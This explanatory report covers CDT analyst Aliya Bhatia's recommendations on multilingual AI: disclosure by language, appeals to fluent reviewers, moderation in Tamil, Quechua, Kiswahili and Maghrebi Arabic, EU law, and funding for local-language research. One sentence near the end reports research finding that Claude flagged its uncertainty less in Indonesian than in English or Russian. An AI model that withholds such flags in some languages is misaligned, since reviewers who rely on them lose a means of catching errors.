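# Aliya Bhatia's policy recommendations on multilingual AI

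## The 2023 report and the technical case behind its advice

Aliya Bhatia is a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington, D.C., nonprofit that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology since 1996. Bhatia's author page at Lawfare lists free expression, online safety and multilingual access to the internet as areas of work. In May 2023, Bhatia and Gabriel Nicholas, then a research fellow at CDT, published *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report on what happens when companies and governments use large language models to analyze content in languages other than English. These models learn which words tend to appear together from enormous amounts of text. Content analysis uses software to draw information from text, for example to detect hate speech or screen job applications. This use was already common when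 the report came out. Meta said that its XLM-R model could detect harmful content in 100 languages, and Alphabet's Perspective API scored posts for toxicity in eighteen. The report's advice is joint work and states CDT's views.

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies | Disclose when, how and in which languages they use large language models. Keep the systems to narrow tasks, and let people appeal to human reviewers who know the language. Bring in language and local experts to improve quality in each language. |
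| Researchers and funders | Fund the research communities that work on particular languages. Measure and address the models' effects on the people who speak them. |
| Governments | Never rely solely on these systems for high-stakes decisions. Do not require online services, directly or in effect, to use automated content analysis. Convene companies, affected users and others to discuss standards. |

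### How a model borrows from English

A language model trains by predicting missing words, and this builds a kind of map, called the representation space, on which words and phrases that often occur near one another lie close together. A developer can then adapt the model to a specific task, such as spotting posts about the weather, with only a little more training, because the map already holds most of the information the task requires. The quality of the map depends on how much text the model trained on, and most languages have far less text available than English.

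A multilingual language model trains on text in many languages at once and represents them all in one shared space. Nicholas and Bhatia illustrated the benefit with the example of a researcher in India who wants to collect every Hindi tweet about the weather. One tweet reads, in translation, "I put a shawl on in August". It is about cold weather but does not contain *thaand*, the Hindi word for cold. A model trained only on Hindi might miss the tweet, because *thaand* may never have appeared near *shaal* (shawl) in its training text.

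A model also trained on English can connect *thaand* and *shaal* through three links. In its training data, *thaand* appears near "cold", *shaal* appears near "shawl", and "cold" appears near "shawl" in the much larger body of English text. The two Hindi words therefore end up close together on the map, even if they never appear together in a Hindi sentence. Borrowed words, numbers and web addresses that recur across languages also help to connect the languages on the map, and developers can strengthen these connections by adding sentences paired with their translations.

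In 2023 researchers disagreed about why this works. Some thought the models learned concepts independent of any language, while others thought they were only good imitators. For policy, it matters more that the link between the two Hindi words came from English. Borrowing from English works when speakers of both languages associate the same things, but it introduces errors when they don't.

### The resourcedness gap

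How much a multilingual model draws on other languages to process a given one depends on the resourcedness gap, the difference between languages in the amount, quality and variety of text available for training and testing. Nicholas and Bhatia took their categories from a 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues.

| Resource level | Number of languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
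| Extremely high | 1 | 1.1 billion | English |
| High | 6 | 2.7 billion | Arabic, Mandarin, Spanish |
| Medium | Dozens | 2.7 billion | Hindi, Bengali, Portuguese |
| Low | Hundreds | 0.5 billion | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| Extremely low | Thousands | 1.1 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |

The boundaries between resource levels are loose, and Nicholas and Bhatia call Assamese low-resource in one sentence and medium-resource in the next. The extremes are still clear. Google trained mBERT, its multilingual model of that period, on 15.5 GB of English and as little as 10 MB of Yoruba, a ratio of about 1,500 to one. The text available in small languages is also often poor. Much of it comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records, and for many low-resource languages, automatic tools mislabel the language of around 95% of the text they collect from the web.

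The data gap between English and other languages remains. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a language benchmark from the translation company RWS, puts English at 41% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers train on. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each made up about 0.0001%.

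### Four limits and the advice they support

Developers who lack text by native speakers often train models on text machine-translated from English. Translated text differs from what native speakers write and can lose important meanings. The Basque word *uso* means dove, but it can also be an emasculating insult. A model that learned the word through translation would associate it with "peace" and might overlook it in a call for violence. Test sets have the same weakness. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 26 languages using only tests translated from English. These problems are the reason for the advice to pay language communities to build their own datasets and to include native speakers in companies' testing.

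Even good native text may lack local context. In Assam, in northeast India, "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a coded slur because it casts Assamese Muslims as foreigners. The phrase is neutral in many other places, and a model that relies on Bengali to understand Assamese could carry over the neutral meaning. This risk is why Nicholas and Bhatia advise that reviewers know the language in which a system operates. It is also a reason to oppose laws that would force services to automate removal. Both the Basque and the Assamese cases are thought experiments, and Nicholas and Bhatia did not report a deployed system that made either mistake. For measured evidence, they cited a 2022 study by Lin and colleagues, in which multilingual models detected hate speech no better than random guessing in some languages.

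Under the "curse of multilinguality", the more languages a model covers, the less it can capture what is distinctive about each. Languages similar to a well-resourced one suffer less. In one test, mBERT did better in Swiss German than in Estonian, and better in Estonian than in Uyghur. A model can also hold only a limited vocabulary of words and word fragments, and English takes up much of it. Someone has to choose which languages lose out, and Nicholas and Bhatia expected companies to favour speakers with more money and political power. This supports disclosure for each language, as well as their criticism that Meta (200 languages) and Google (1,000) were racing to cover the most languages when nobody had said what it means for a model to "work" in one.

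The remaining limit is that failures are hard to find and fix. Google researchers noticed that a toxicity model flagged tweets with the Italian word *sfiga*, "bad luck", as hate speech. Only three training examples contained that string of letters, and two were labelled hate speech because *sfigati* means "losers". The researchers could trace the fault in Italian, but Nicholas and Bhatia imagined a multilingual model that applied the same association to Turkish and flagged the Turkish word for "unlucky". An engineer who knew no Italian would struggle to find the cause. If nobody can reliably catch such errors in advance, people need a way to challenge them afterwards, which is the argument for appeals, human oversight of high-stakes decisions and research into why models err.

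### How far the case holds in late 2026

The performance figures in *Lost in Translation* are now history. They describe mBERT, XLM-R and their contemporaries, and current models do far better.

The gap with English on tests of general knowledge has become small for many widely spoken languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page, reports each Claude model's scores on a professionally translated test as a percentage of its English score. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, reached 96.8% in Hindi, 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. Results vary widely by model. In another edition of the page, the Yoruba figure was 46.1% for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small older model, and 78.9% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic uses a test that covers 42 languages for its current models. In independent testing reported on Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged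 93.2% across languages including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese.

These scores may overstate the models' language skills. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that a model's rank on a popular multilingual knowledge test closely matched its rank on an English one (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most errors came from wrong facts, and few from misreading the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever language they answered in. On this evidence, a model's score can rise because it knows more facts, even if it is no better at the language.

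Their alternative was to have a model translate English texts through four other languages in turn and back into English, then count how many scored 80 or more for quality, the usual pass mark. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, had a pass rate of 97.0% on chains of well-resourced languages and 59.2% on chains with low-resource languages. The next best model reached 32.0% on the low-resource chains. The drop is very large, but errors compound along each chain, so these are not pass rates for any single language. Skorobogat and colleagues also checked their method against users' ratings in only seven languages, all of them well-resourced.

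Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on 29 languages using single round-trip translations, from English into one language and back. On a scale from 0 to 1, German averaged 0.88 across the models, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. A language's score closely followed the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl (r = 0.86), much as the 2023 argument would predict. But the gap is narrowing. Between the oldest models in the set, from May 2024, and the newest, from June 2026, the trend for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Well-resourced languages also rose, from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gains for low-resource languages did not come at their expense, as a strict reading of the curse of multilinguality would suggest. Maltese is a useful precedent for the advice to funders because it scored about 0.74 on very little web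 text. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to curated translations and institutional support for an official EU language.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) suggests that scarce data explains only a small part of the remaining loss. The study isolated the effect of language more tightly than most. Five models answered the same questions in English about 150 articles, and only the language of the article changed. Scores fell by about 17% from the English level. Portuguese, the well-resourced comparison, lost 0.061 points from an English score of 0.456, and the other 16 languages lost only 0.016 more on average, so most of the loss came from leaving English at all. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because the score counts words shared with an English reference answer, which favours answers drawn from an English article. Human judges did modestly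 prefer the answers from better-resourced languages, choosing them in 61.6% of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

The gap is wider when models have to act. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal, built in identical versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% of tasks in English, and between 8.9 points (Hindi) and 15.6 points (Urdu) fewer in the other languages. It lost more than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost only 1.5 to 7.3 points. In one failure, an agent shopping in Bengali found the right product but skipped the price filter and picked an item over the buyer's limit.

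The choice of model therefore matters most in languages with the least data. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and the average score was lower in the other eight than in English. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 percentage points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. Marketing is a poor guide to which model to choose. *Left Behind* (2026) tested models in Kazakh and Mongolian, where they scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower than in English. The only model designed for wide language coverage did worst, and it answered in a related but wrong language.

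None of these studies tests content moderation, the use that most concerned Nicholas and Bhatia, though CDT's later research on moderation in four languages comes closer. The nearest evidence here is a grammar test by Burkert and colleagues, which asked models to judge text rather than produce it. On deliberately hard sentences, 29 of the 53 models did no better than chance, and they tended to miss errors. The same models did well on ordinary errors. So a model that writes a language fluently can still miss errors that an educated native speaker would catch, at least in difficult cases.

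### Which arguments need weak models

Policy can no longer safely assume that AI works badly in every language other than English. The best models come close to their English results on many tasks in Hindi or Portuguese, though the 2023 warning still largely applies to languages such as Guarani or Fijian. Advice based on poor performance, such as never letting a chatbot entirely replace human staff in public information services, should therefore vary by language and model, and will probably weaken further.

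The argument from local context is less easily outdated. A current model may well recognize the Assamese slur, since campaigners have documented it in English, but it is less likely to recognize one that appeared last month in a language with little text online. Models also behave differently across languages in ways that accuracy scores do not measure. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by the newsletter writer hilaryan (2026), describes Anthropic research in which Claude tended to challenge the user's assumptions in Russian and English, but in Indonesian carried out requests without flagging its uncertainty. A reviewer who relies on such flags would get fewer of them in Indonesian.

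Concerns about opacity and the right to appeal depend much less on average accuracy. A service that checked ten million posts a day and erred on 1% of them would make 100,000 wrong decisions daily, and each affected user would need a reviewer who could read the post. Someone whose housing application fails has a claim to a reason and a remedy, however well the system performs overall. The reasoning that current models write out may help a reviewer, but it is mostly in English, which the applicant may not read.

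Nicholas and Bhatia argued against mandatory automated moderation because the software is imprecise and because governments can use it to suppress dissent. Better models weaken the first objection but strengthen the second, since a government can find its critics more easily with software that understands their language.

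## What companies should disclose and who should review their decisions

Nicholas and Bhatia asked companies that build language models into their systems to publish how they use the models, in which languages, and which languages the models were trained on. In 2023 most companies only advertised what their AI could do. A few of the largest also released research versions of their models, but these differed from the versions in their products, so outsiders could study them and still not know how the products handled their language.

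A list of supported languages doesn't show how much training text a model has in each one. A company can run a model in a listed language that hardly appears in its training text. Nicholas and Bhatia therefore pointed to the documentation of BigScience, an open research project, as an example of how developers can show how much training text comes from each language and where they got it.

For *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, a study of abuse on TikTok and YouTube, Thakur (2026) trained a version of XLM-R on English and Spanish examples of gender-based abuse and ran it on 28,625 comments under videos by Quechua women. It flagged 15.3% of them, but 30.5% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, where the classifier was unlikely to work well. When Thakur kept only confident results for comments in Spanish and English, the share fell to 5.9%, partly because of the stricter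 confidence threshold. Still, a reader who saw only the 15.3% figure and didn't know the training languages would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Narrow uses, appeals and impact assessments

Nicholas and Bhatia also advised companies to use these systems only for narrow tasks, though they did not say how narrow. A filter that flags possible threats for a person to read is easier to test than one that enforces all of a service's rules, and its mistakes do less harm. Now that a single general-purpose model can apply all the rules, companies have to keep its task narrow by limiting what they let it decide.

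They recommended that appeals go to people proficient in the language the system is operating in. They thought this especially important where a decision restricts speech or access to information, or determines whether someone gets housing, education or social security.

They also wanted companies to publish human rights impact assessments at every stage, from development to evaluation after launch. These assessments examine how a product could harm people's rights. A company should consider the risks to speakers of each language before it uses the model in that language.

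Meta's record in South Asia shows why timing and publication matter. Bhatia and Elswah (2025) recount in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* that critics accused social media companies of failing to moderate incitement before the 2018 riots in Sri Lanka. Meta commissioned an investigation, apologised in 2020, and promised to hire more staff who spoke Sinhala and Tamil. The public could hold the company to those promises, but they came two years after the violence. Meta also assessed its effects in India but had not published that assessment when Bhatia and Elswah wrote.

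### The four-language study

CDT's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) later examined how moderation works in practice in four low-resource languages: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, and Quechua (a group of Indigenous Andean languages). Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company policy staff, digital rights advocates and content creators. They also held focus groups with 25 creators and users in the Maghreb and roundtables with 39 language-technology experts.

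Their survey reached 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. Local partner organisations circulated it and offered respondents US$10. Bhatia and Elswah also recruited Tamil speakers through interviewees and a Tamil forum on Reddit. These methods do not produce a representative sample. Thakur calls the Quechua part a convenience sample, and about 85% of its respondents had a university degree.

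| Language | Respondents | Had content removed or restricted | Worried about platforms silencing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 57.8% | 76% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42.2% | 66% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41.4% | 61% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22.4% | 65% |

Overall, 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, and about 67% had themselves reported other people's content.

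Users' reports of wrongful moderation don't measure error rates, because nobody checked the removed posts against the platforms' rules, and some removals were surely correct. The survey also had no English-speaking comparison group, so it cannot show that these users fare worse than English speakers. Users' levels of worry didn't closely match how often they had posts removed. Kiswahili speakers had by far the fewest removals but worried about as much as Quechua speakers.

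Users also have difficulty knowing why a platform acted. Of 83 Tamil speakers who gave a reason for a removal, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, 12 thought they had broken the rules, and only one blamed a failure to understand the language. These answers are weak evidence either way on whether misunderstanding is the main problem, because users whose posts disappear can't tell a misreading from a political decision.

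The interviews are better evidence because moderators and policy staff were describing their own work. They show how review can fail, but not how often it does.

### Why adding a person is not enough

The 2023 advice relied on reviewers who know the language to correct a machine's mistakes, but many of the moderators in the 2025 study did not know the dialects they judged. The outsourcing firms that moderate Kiswahili hired mostly Kenyans, largely to avoid visa paperwork, and had them review posts from Tanzania too. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *shoga*, which can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more likely means "gay" in Kenya. A Kenyan moderator could mistake a Tanzanian's friendly greeting for an insult. Tunisian moderators likewise received posts from the Gulf, and small Quechua teams had to cover varieties that differ greatly.

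Moderators' training usually lasted two weeks and used Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities. It ended with a dialect test and a policy test, which moderators described as easy. After training, they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that would leave 25 to 36 seconds per item.

Some reviewers saw posts only in translation. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Reviewers at other companies read Tamil posts in English translation without knowing what the original language was. Reviewers who see only a translation cannot correct its errors. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English-speaking reviewers rated the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native speakers. Machine translation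 has improved since, but Quechua was still among the lowest-scoring languages in the round-trip tests described earlier.

Fluent reviewers still have to apply the company's rules. Quechua moderators worked from policies translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. One told Thakur that hate speech in Indigenous languages is expressed in a whole phrase or concept, while her company looked for single words. When Quechua had no equivalent term, she had to submit a report explaining why the post deserved the same treatment as one in Spanish. Other former moderators said harmful posts stayed up because no Spanish equivalent existed and the moderators could not point to a clear violation.

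The 2025 recommendations therefore go well beyond appeals. Elswah and colleagues want companies to bring in linguistic and cultural expertise when they write policies and build tools. They also ask companies to hire moderators from across a language's dialects, train them for longer, judge them on accuracy more than volume, and let them contact the policy team directly. They want moderators to get better pay and psychological support as well. Exhausted moderators make worse decisions, and companies use those decisions to train automated systems, so the errors can spread.

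Matching reviewers to posts is feasible at a small scale. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, has moderators from each Kiswahili-speaking country review posts from their own country. It is unclear whether a service with billions of posts could afford this. Bhatia and Elswah limit the cost by recommending native speakers particularly for borderline posts and appeals.

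Companies gave another reason for sending posts to whichever reviewer is available, which is that one set of rules for all regions is easier to enforce consistently and harder for a government to influence. The concern is fair, since TikTok adapted some of its rules to regional norms, and its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but allow the same video from Tunisia. But a company can match reviewers to languages and still apply the same rules everywhere, because the reviewer's job is to establish what the post means.

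### A removed Tamil post

Suppose a historian in Chennai posts a newspaper clipping from the 1980s about the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, the armed separatist group in Sri Lanka's civil war, which many governments have listed as terrorist. Tamil speakers told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had removed archival material of this kind. At present the historian may learn only that the post violated the community guidelines. A notice of the kind Elswah and colleagues propose might contain the following:

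| What the notice covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Human or automated decision | An automated tool removed your post. |
| Training in the language | The tool did not train on Tamil. |
| Policy | Your post broke our rule against supporting dangerous organisations. |
| Appeal | You can ask for a review through the link below. |

The historian can now argue that the clipping documents the group without supporting it, and that a tool with no training in Tamil may have missed the difference. If the notice had shown that a person made the decision, the historian might have done better to challenge the rule itself. Researchers who collected many such notices could also check whether removals cluster in languages the tools weren't trained on.

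The proposal's most important gap is that the historian can't learn from this notice whether the person hearing the appeal reads Tamil. A reviewer who sees only an English translation may repeat the mistake, so the notice should name the language in which the reviewer will read the post.

The line about training is also less useful than it looks. Most large multilingual models were trained on at least some Tamil, so companies could usually answer yes truthfully, even if the training data contained very little of it. Results from tests on posts by Tamil speakers would be more informative, especially if the tests included the mix of Tamil and English in Latin letters that many people type.

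Bhatia and Elswah also recommend that companies disclose whether a government asked for content to be removed. This may be the most valuable disclosure for the many Tamil speakers who suspect political censorship.

### Would disclosure help people evade moderation?

If a company admits that it barely moderates a language, people may use that language to break the rules. Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they already did this, posting in Quechua what a platform would probably remove in Spanish, because Quechua so often went unmoderated.

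The people best able to exploit the gap in moderation had found it without any disclosure, though, and so had the targets of abuse. One Quechua creator told Thakur that platforms already regulated abusive words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua, and another filtered words out of her own comments. Secrecy mostly hides such gaps from outsiders who might press the company to close them.

Secrecy can also hide a company's unused capacity to moderate content. A former policy employee of a US company told Bhatia and Elswah that, after the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, the company deployed a classifier that limited hate speech in Tamil and Sinhala. The company kept quiet about the classifier, and the employee could not say whether the company had failed to limit hate speech earlier because it lacked the tools or the will.

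Disclosure still carries some risk, because a public list would alert people to gaps they had not noticed, and AI translation now lets someone who speaks no Quechua write abuse in it. Companies can limit this risk by publishing their coverage of each language while withholding the keywords and thresholds their filters use. They could also tell a regulator about the worst gaps first and publish after a fixed delay. The case for disclosure is stronger, since companies are unlikely to close gaps that nobody outside can document.

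### How far EU law meets these demands

The closest legal counterpart to CDT's recommendations is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The EU AI Act adds a duty for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. Together, the two laws cover part of what CDT wants.

| Demand | Nearest EU rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
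| Disclose use by language | The largest platforms report their moderators, and the accuracy of their automated tools, for each official EU language | Every other language |
| Disclose training languages | Developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content | Any duty to give the amount of text in each language, or to say which services use the model |
| Explain each decision | Platforms state the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision | Whether the tool trained on the language |
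| Appeals to reviewers who know the language | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | An explicit requirement to know the language |
| Published impact assessments | The largest platforms assess risks every year, taking account of language, and publish reports | Smaller platforms, and effects outside the EU |

The DSA's reporting rules are already in use. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that the largest platforms must also describe their moderators' linguistic expertise, training and support. Early reports varied so much that they were hard to compare. The European Commission has since required platforms to use common, machine-readable templates, and they published the first reports using these in February 2026.

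Outsiders can use such figures to check a company's claims. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the moderator counts of six large platforms with estimates of the amount of content in each language. On the smaller platforms, millions of EU users had no moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content. Moderator counts don't measure the quality of moderators' decisions, but no outsider could have made this comparison without the companies' disclosures.

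None of the four languages in the 2025 study is an official EU language. A College of Europe policy brief identifies the same gap for languages that are widely used in Europe but lack official status. If the historian in the earlier example lived in Paris, the DSA would entitle them to a "clear and specific" explanation (quoted in *Automated Transparency*, 2024). They could also complain to the platform, but it would not have to report whether it employed anyone who reads Tamil.

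How much human review a complaint must get is disputed. Article 20 of the DSA requires staff to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". A 2024 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that this wording leaves room for people to oversee the system without examining every complaint. On that reading, a company could let AI decide the historian's appeal while a manager monitored overall results, which would fall well short of what Nicholas and Bhatia asked for.

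The AI Act's summary is of limited help to someone whose post has disappeared. It describes the model in general, while the historian needs to know about the system that the platform built with it. The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models, and a classifier that only detects hate speech would probably not count as one. The duty has covered new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

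### Replacing reviewers with AI

Bhatia and Elswah wrote in May 2025 that companies were cutting user safety staff and using more automated tools to fill the gap. Meta was also planning to rely more on user reports and less on proactive detection, but reporting systems had served Tamil speakers badly. About 63% of those who had reported content told CDT that their reports did not help and the content stayed up. Kiswahili speakers fared better, with about 46% saying that the platform took action.

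For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who worked on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. The experts had doubts about the tools of that period. According to the paper, common ways of preparing text for analysis, designed for English, led to critical errors in all four languages. Tamil, for instance, can join several words into one that means "an attempt of struggle at a mathematical institution", and a training set may never contain that exact form.

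Current models handle such languages much better, and one may well judge a typical Tamil post more accurately than a hurried moderator reading a translation. None of these studies made that comparison, and CDT's interviews ended in April 2025. A company could make it without much difficulty by having native speakers label a sample of real posts, then scoring its AI and human reviewers against those labels.

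Where AI does as well as qualified reviewers, there is little reason to require people to make every first decision. The case for human review is stronger on appeal, because a second AI system may have learned from much the same text as the first and make the same mistakes. A reviewer from the community is less likely to repeat them. Companies that automate most of their moderation would therefore still need people who know each language to hear appeals and label the posts used to test the system.

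## Paying for local-language research and testing models in more languages

Companies can't publish test results for a language or improve their systems in it unless somebody builds the datasets and tests. For most languages, hardly anyone pays for that work. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, a September 2023 journal commentary by Nicholas and Bhatia, explains why and suggests what funders could do.

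Research on English builds on itself, in what Nicholas and Bhatia call a virtuous cycle. A new dataset lets researchers train models and write tests to compare them. Publishing the results improves the reputations of the researchers, journals and conferences, and leads to products. Other researchers and companies then want more data. Every step is harder in languages with little text, where they see a vicious cycle. Data takes more work to collect, few prestigious journals or conferences cover these languages, and without publications researchers struggle to win grants for the next dataset. Nicholas and Bhatia want funders to pay for the early rounds of research in neglected languages, until the work attracts enough people and money to continue by itself.

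### Why companies and academics underinvest

The commentary describes a free-rider problem. Text on the public web is what economists call a public good, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. If Meta paid to put thousands of well-written Amharic documents online, Google could scrape them the next day at almost no cost. Every company would gain from better Amharic data, but each does best by waiting for another to pay.

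That explanation is incomplete, because a company could buy data and keep it private. Nicholas and Bhatia also argue that the returns are too small. Scraping works badly in low-resource languages, so a developer has to find and scan texts, then hire and train native speakers to label them. Developers may not recover this expense for languages of poorer countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. Private datasets would not start the cycle anyway, since outside researchers could not build on them.

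Companies pay for local-language research where the market is big enough. Google has funded Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). This fits Bhatia's argument, which allowed for investment in larger and wealthier markets, but it doesn't show whether companies would also fund work on languages with smaller markets, such as Quechua.

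The evidence on academic research is a count of the languages named in the abstracts of 5,290 papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, between May 2022 and January 2023. English appeared in 311 and German, the next most common, in 27, a ratio of about 12 to 1. But 4,720 abstracts named no language, and such papers are almost always about English. Counting these as English would raise the ratio to about 186 to 1, so the commentary's estimate of 100 to 1 looks conservative.

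### Two models of funding

The closest precedent Nicholas and Bhatia found was LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2015 to 2020. It paid for software to translate low-resource languages and extract information from them, so that US humanitarian teams could work where people spoke those languages. The programme produced many good datasets, which were still improving models in 2023.

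However, all $26 million went to large American universities and defence contractors, and none directly to researchers in the language communities. DARPA also wanted models that could quickly learn any new language from a little text, because it could not know where the next emergency would be. Companies now build models in much the same way. The commentary argues that this approach may be fine for basic translation but sacrifices the depth that content moderation requires.

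The Italian Association for Computational Linguistics hosts EVALITA, where researchers submit datasets for new tasks, such as identifying misogyny or working out when someone wrote a document. Other teams compete to train the best model for each task, and the best results appear in the conference proceedings, which gives teams a reason to work on Italian. Outsiders can reuse the datasets, and Google has used some of them to evaluate and improve its moderation in Italian.

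Italian is an easy case, though, because it has well-established universities and a wealthy home market. EVALITA is therefore better evidence for how to keep a cycle going than for how to start one. Five researchers working on a language can't hold much of a competition. They may first need someone to pay for basic datasets, as LORELEI did, but with the money going to people who speak the language.

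Nicholas and Bhatia would direct research funding to NLP communities, which are networks of researchers working on natural language processing (computing with human language) for a particular language or region. They name Masakhane for African languages, IndoNLP for Indonesian ones, AmericasNLP for the Indigenous languages of the Americas and ARBML for Arabic dialects. These groups often know where the worst research gaps are but lack the funds to fill them. They are also likely to remain after a grant ends, unlike contractors, who move on to other projects.

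The commentary asks funders to support social science alongside the technical work. Studies of how poor moderation harms speakers of a particular language would help companies decide where to spend. Broader research would compare the benefits of better models, such as economic inclusion and protection from scams, with job losses and the dangerous content the same models can produce. Without this broader research, a funder might know that a dataset had improved a model's scores but not whether the language's speakers were better off.

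### The partnership of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together 60 signatories behind a goal close to the one in the commentary. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI serves poorly to be able to use it "in their own language and voice" within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as the World Bank, UNICEF, government bodies and many Indian and African organisations. Meta is not on the list, and Masakhane is the only one of the four NLP communities Nicholas and Bhatia named in 2023 that is.

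Each signatory is to contribute its own resources and expertise, but the announcement doesn't specify an amount of money or data. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI the week before, but for health, education and farming in general. A secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, ABC News reports, and the foundation may nudge partners to fill larger gaps. This gives the partnership some way to notice a signatory that doesn't contribute its share, but no power to make it do so.

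It is also unclear who will control the data. The agreement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises shared data under open licences that "every builder can draw on". It also promises consent, local ownership and data sovereignty, which broadly means that people or countries decide how others use data about them. The partners have given themselves a year to decide how to govern the coalition.

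### Which languages, and on whose terms

A funder can't pay for all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages at once. The 2023 commentary describes what a good project looks like but offers no rule for choosing among languages. Choosing by number of speakers would help the most people for the money, but it would leave until last the smallest languages, which companies are least likely to serve. The Gates-convened partnership will also have an incentive to favor widely spoken languages, because it measures its goal by the number of people.

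Costs also vary between languages. The Coalition on Digital Impact, one of the signatories, has published a report on the minimum dataset needed to include a language in AI (CODI, 2026). If such thresholds prove reliable, funders could look for languages just below them, where a modest grant might make a large difference. But Maltese did well in the translation tests described earlier despite having very little web text, so the amount of data is a poor guide by itself. Funders could also let a community such as Masakhane choose which languages to support in its region, though they would still have to divide the money between regions.

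Releasing language data openly makes it a public good but weakens a community's control over it. If a Quechua radio station releases its archive under an open licence, researchers can use it to build tests and tools. A company can also use it to build a voice product to sell to Quechua speakers, or a government can use it to monitor them, and the station may have no way to object. If the station restricts access instead, it keeps its bargaining power, but fewer people can build on the archive.

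The agreement leaves some room for compromise, since it would open only "non-proprietary" data. Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, runs a platform where communities share datasets on their own terms. For example, a community might allow free use for research but charge companies. Nicholas and Bhatia's preference for local management would help only if it covered decisions like this as well as who collects the recordings.

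### The New Delhi commitment on testing

At the India AI Impact Summit on February 19, 2026, AI developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which included a promise about testing. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the developers, along with the Indian companies Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

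One commitment is to publish data on how people use AI. Under the other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the source of this wording, adds that the signatories keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

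The commitments are voluntary. India's technology minister announced them in a short speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), without giving dates, a list of languages or a measure of success. A company could arguably comply by translating one more English test into Hindi. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

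### What a useful test requires

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment but feared that it would become a box-checking exercise. Their article grew out of a meeting at the summit between researchers and advocates from CDT, two other research and advocacy groups and a George Washington University project. It recommends tests that local people help design and run, and that fit the setting where an AI system will be used. Outsiders should be able to conduct the tests independently, and the results should be public.

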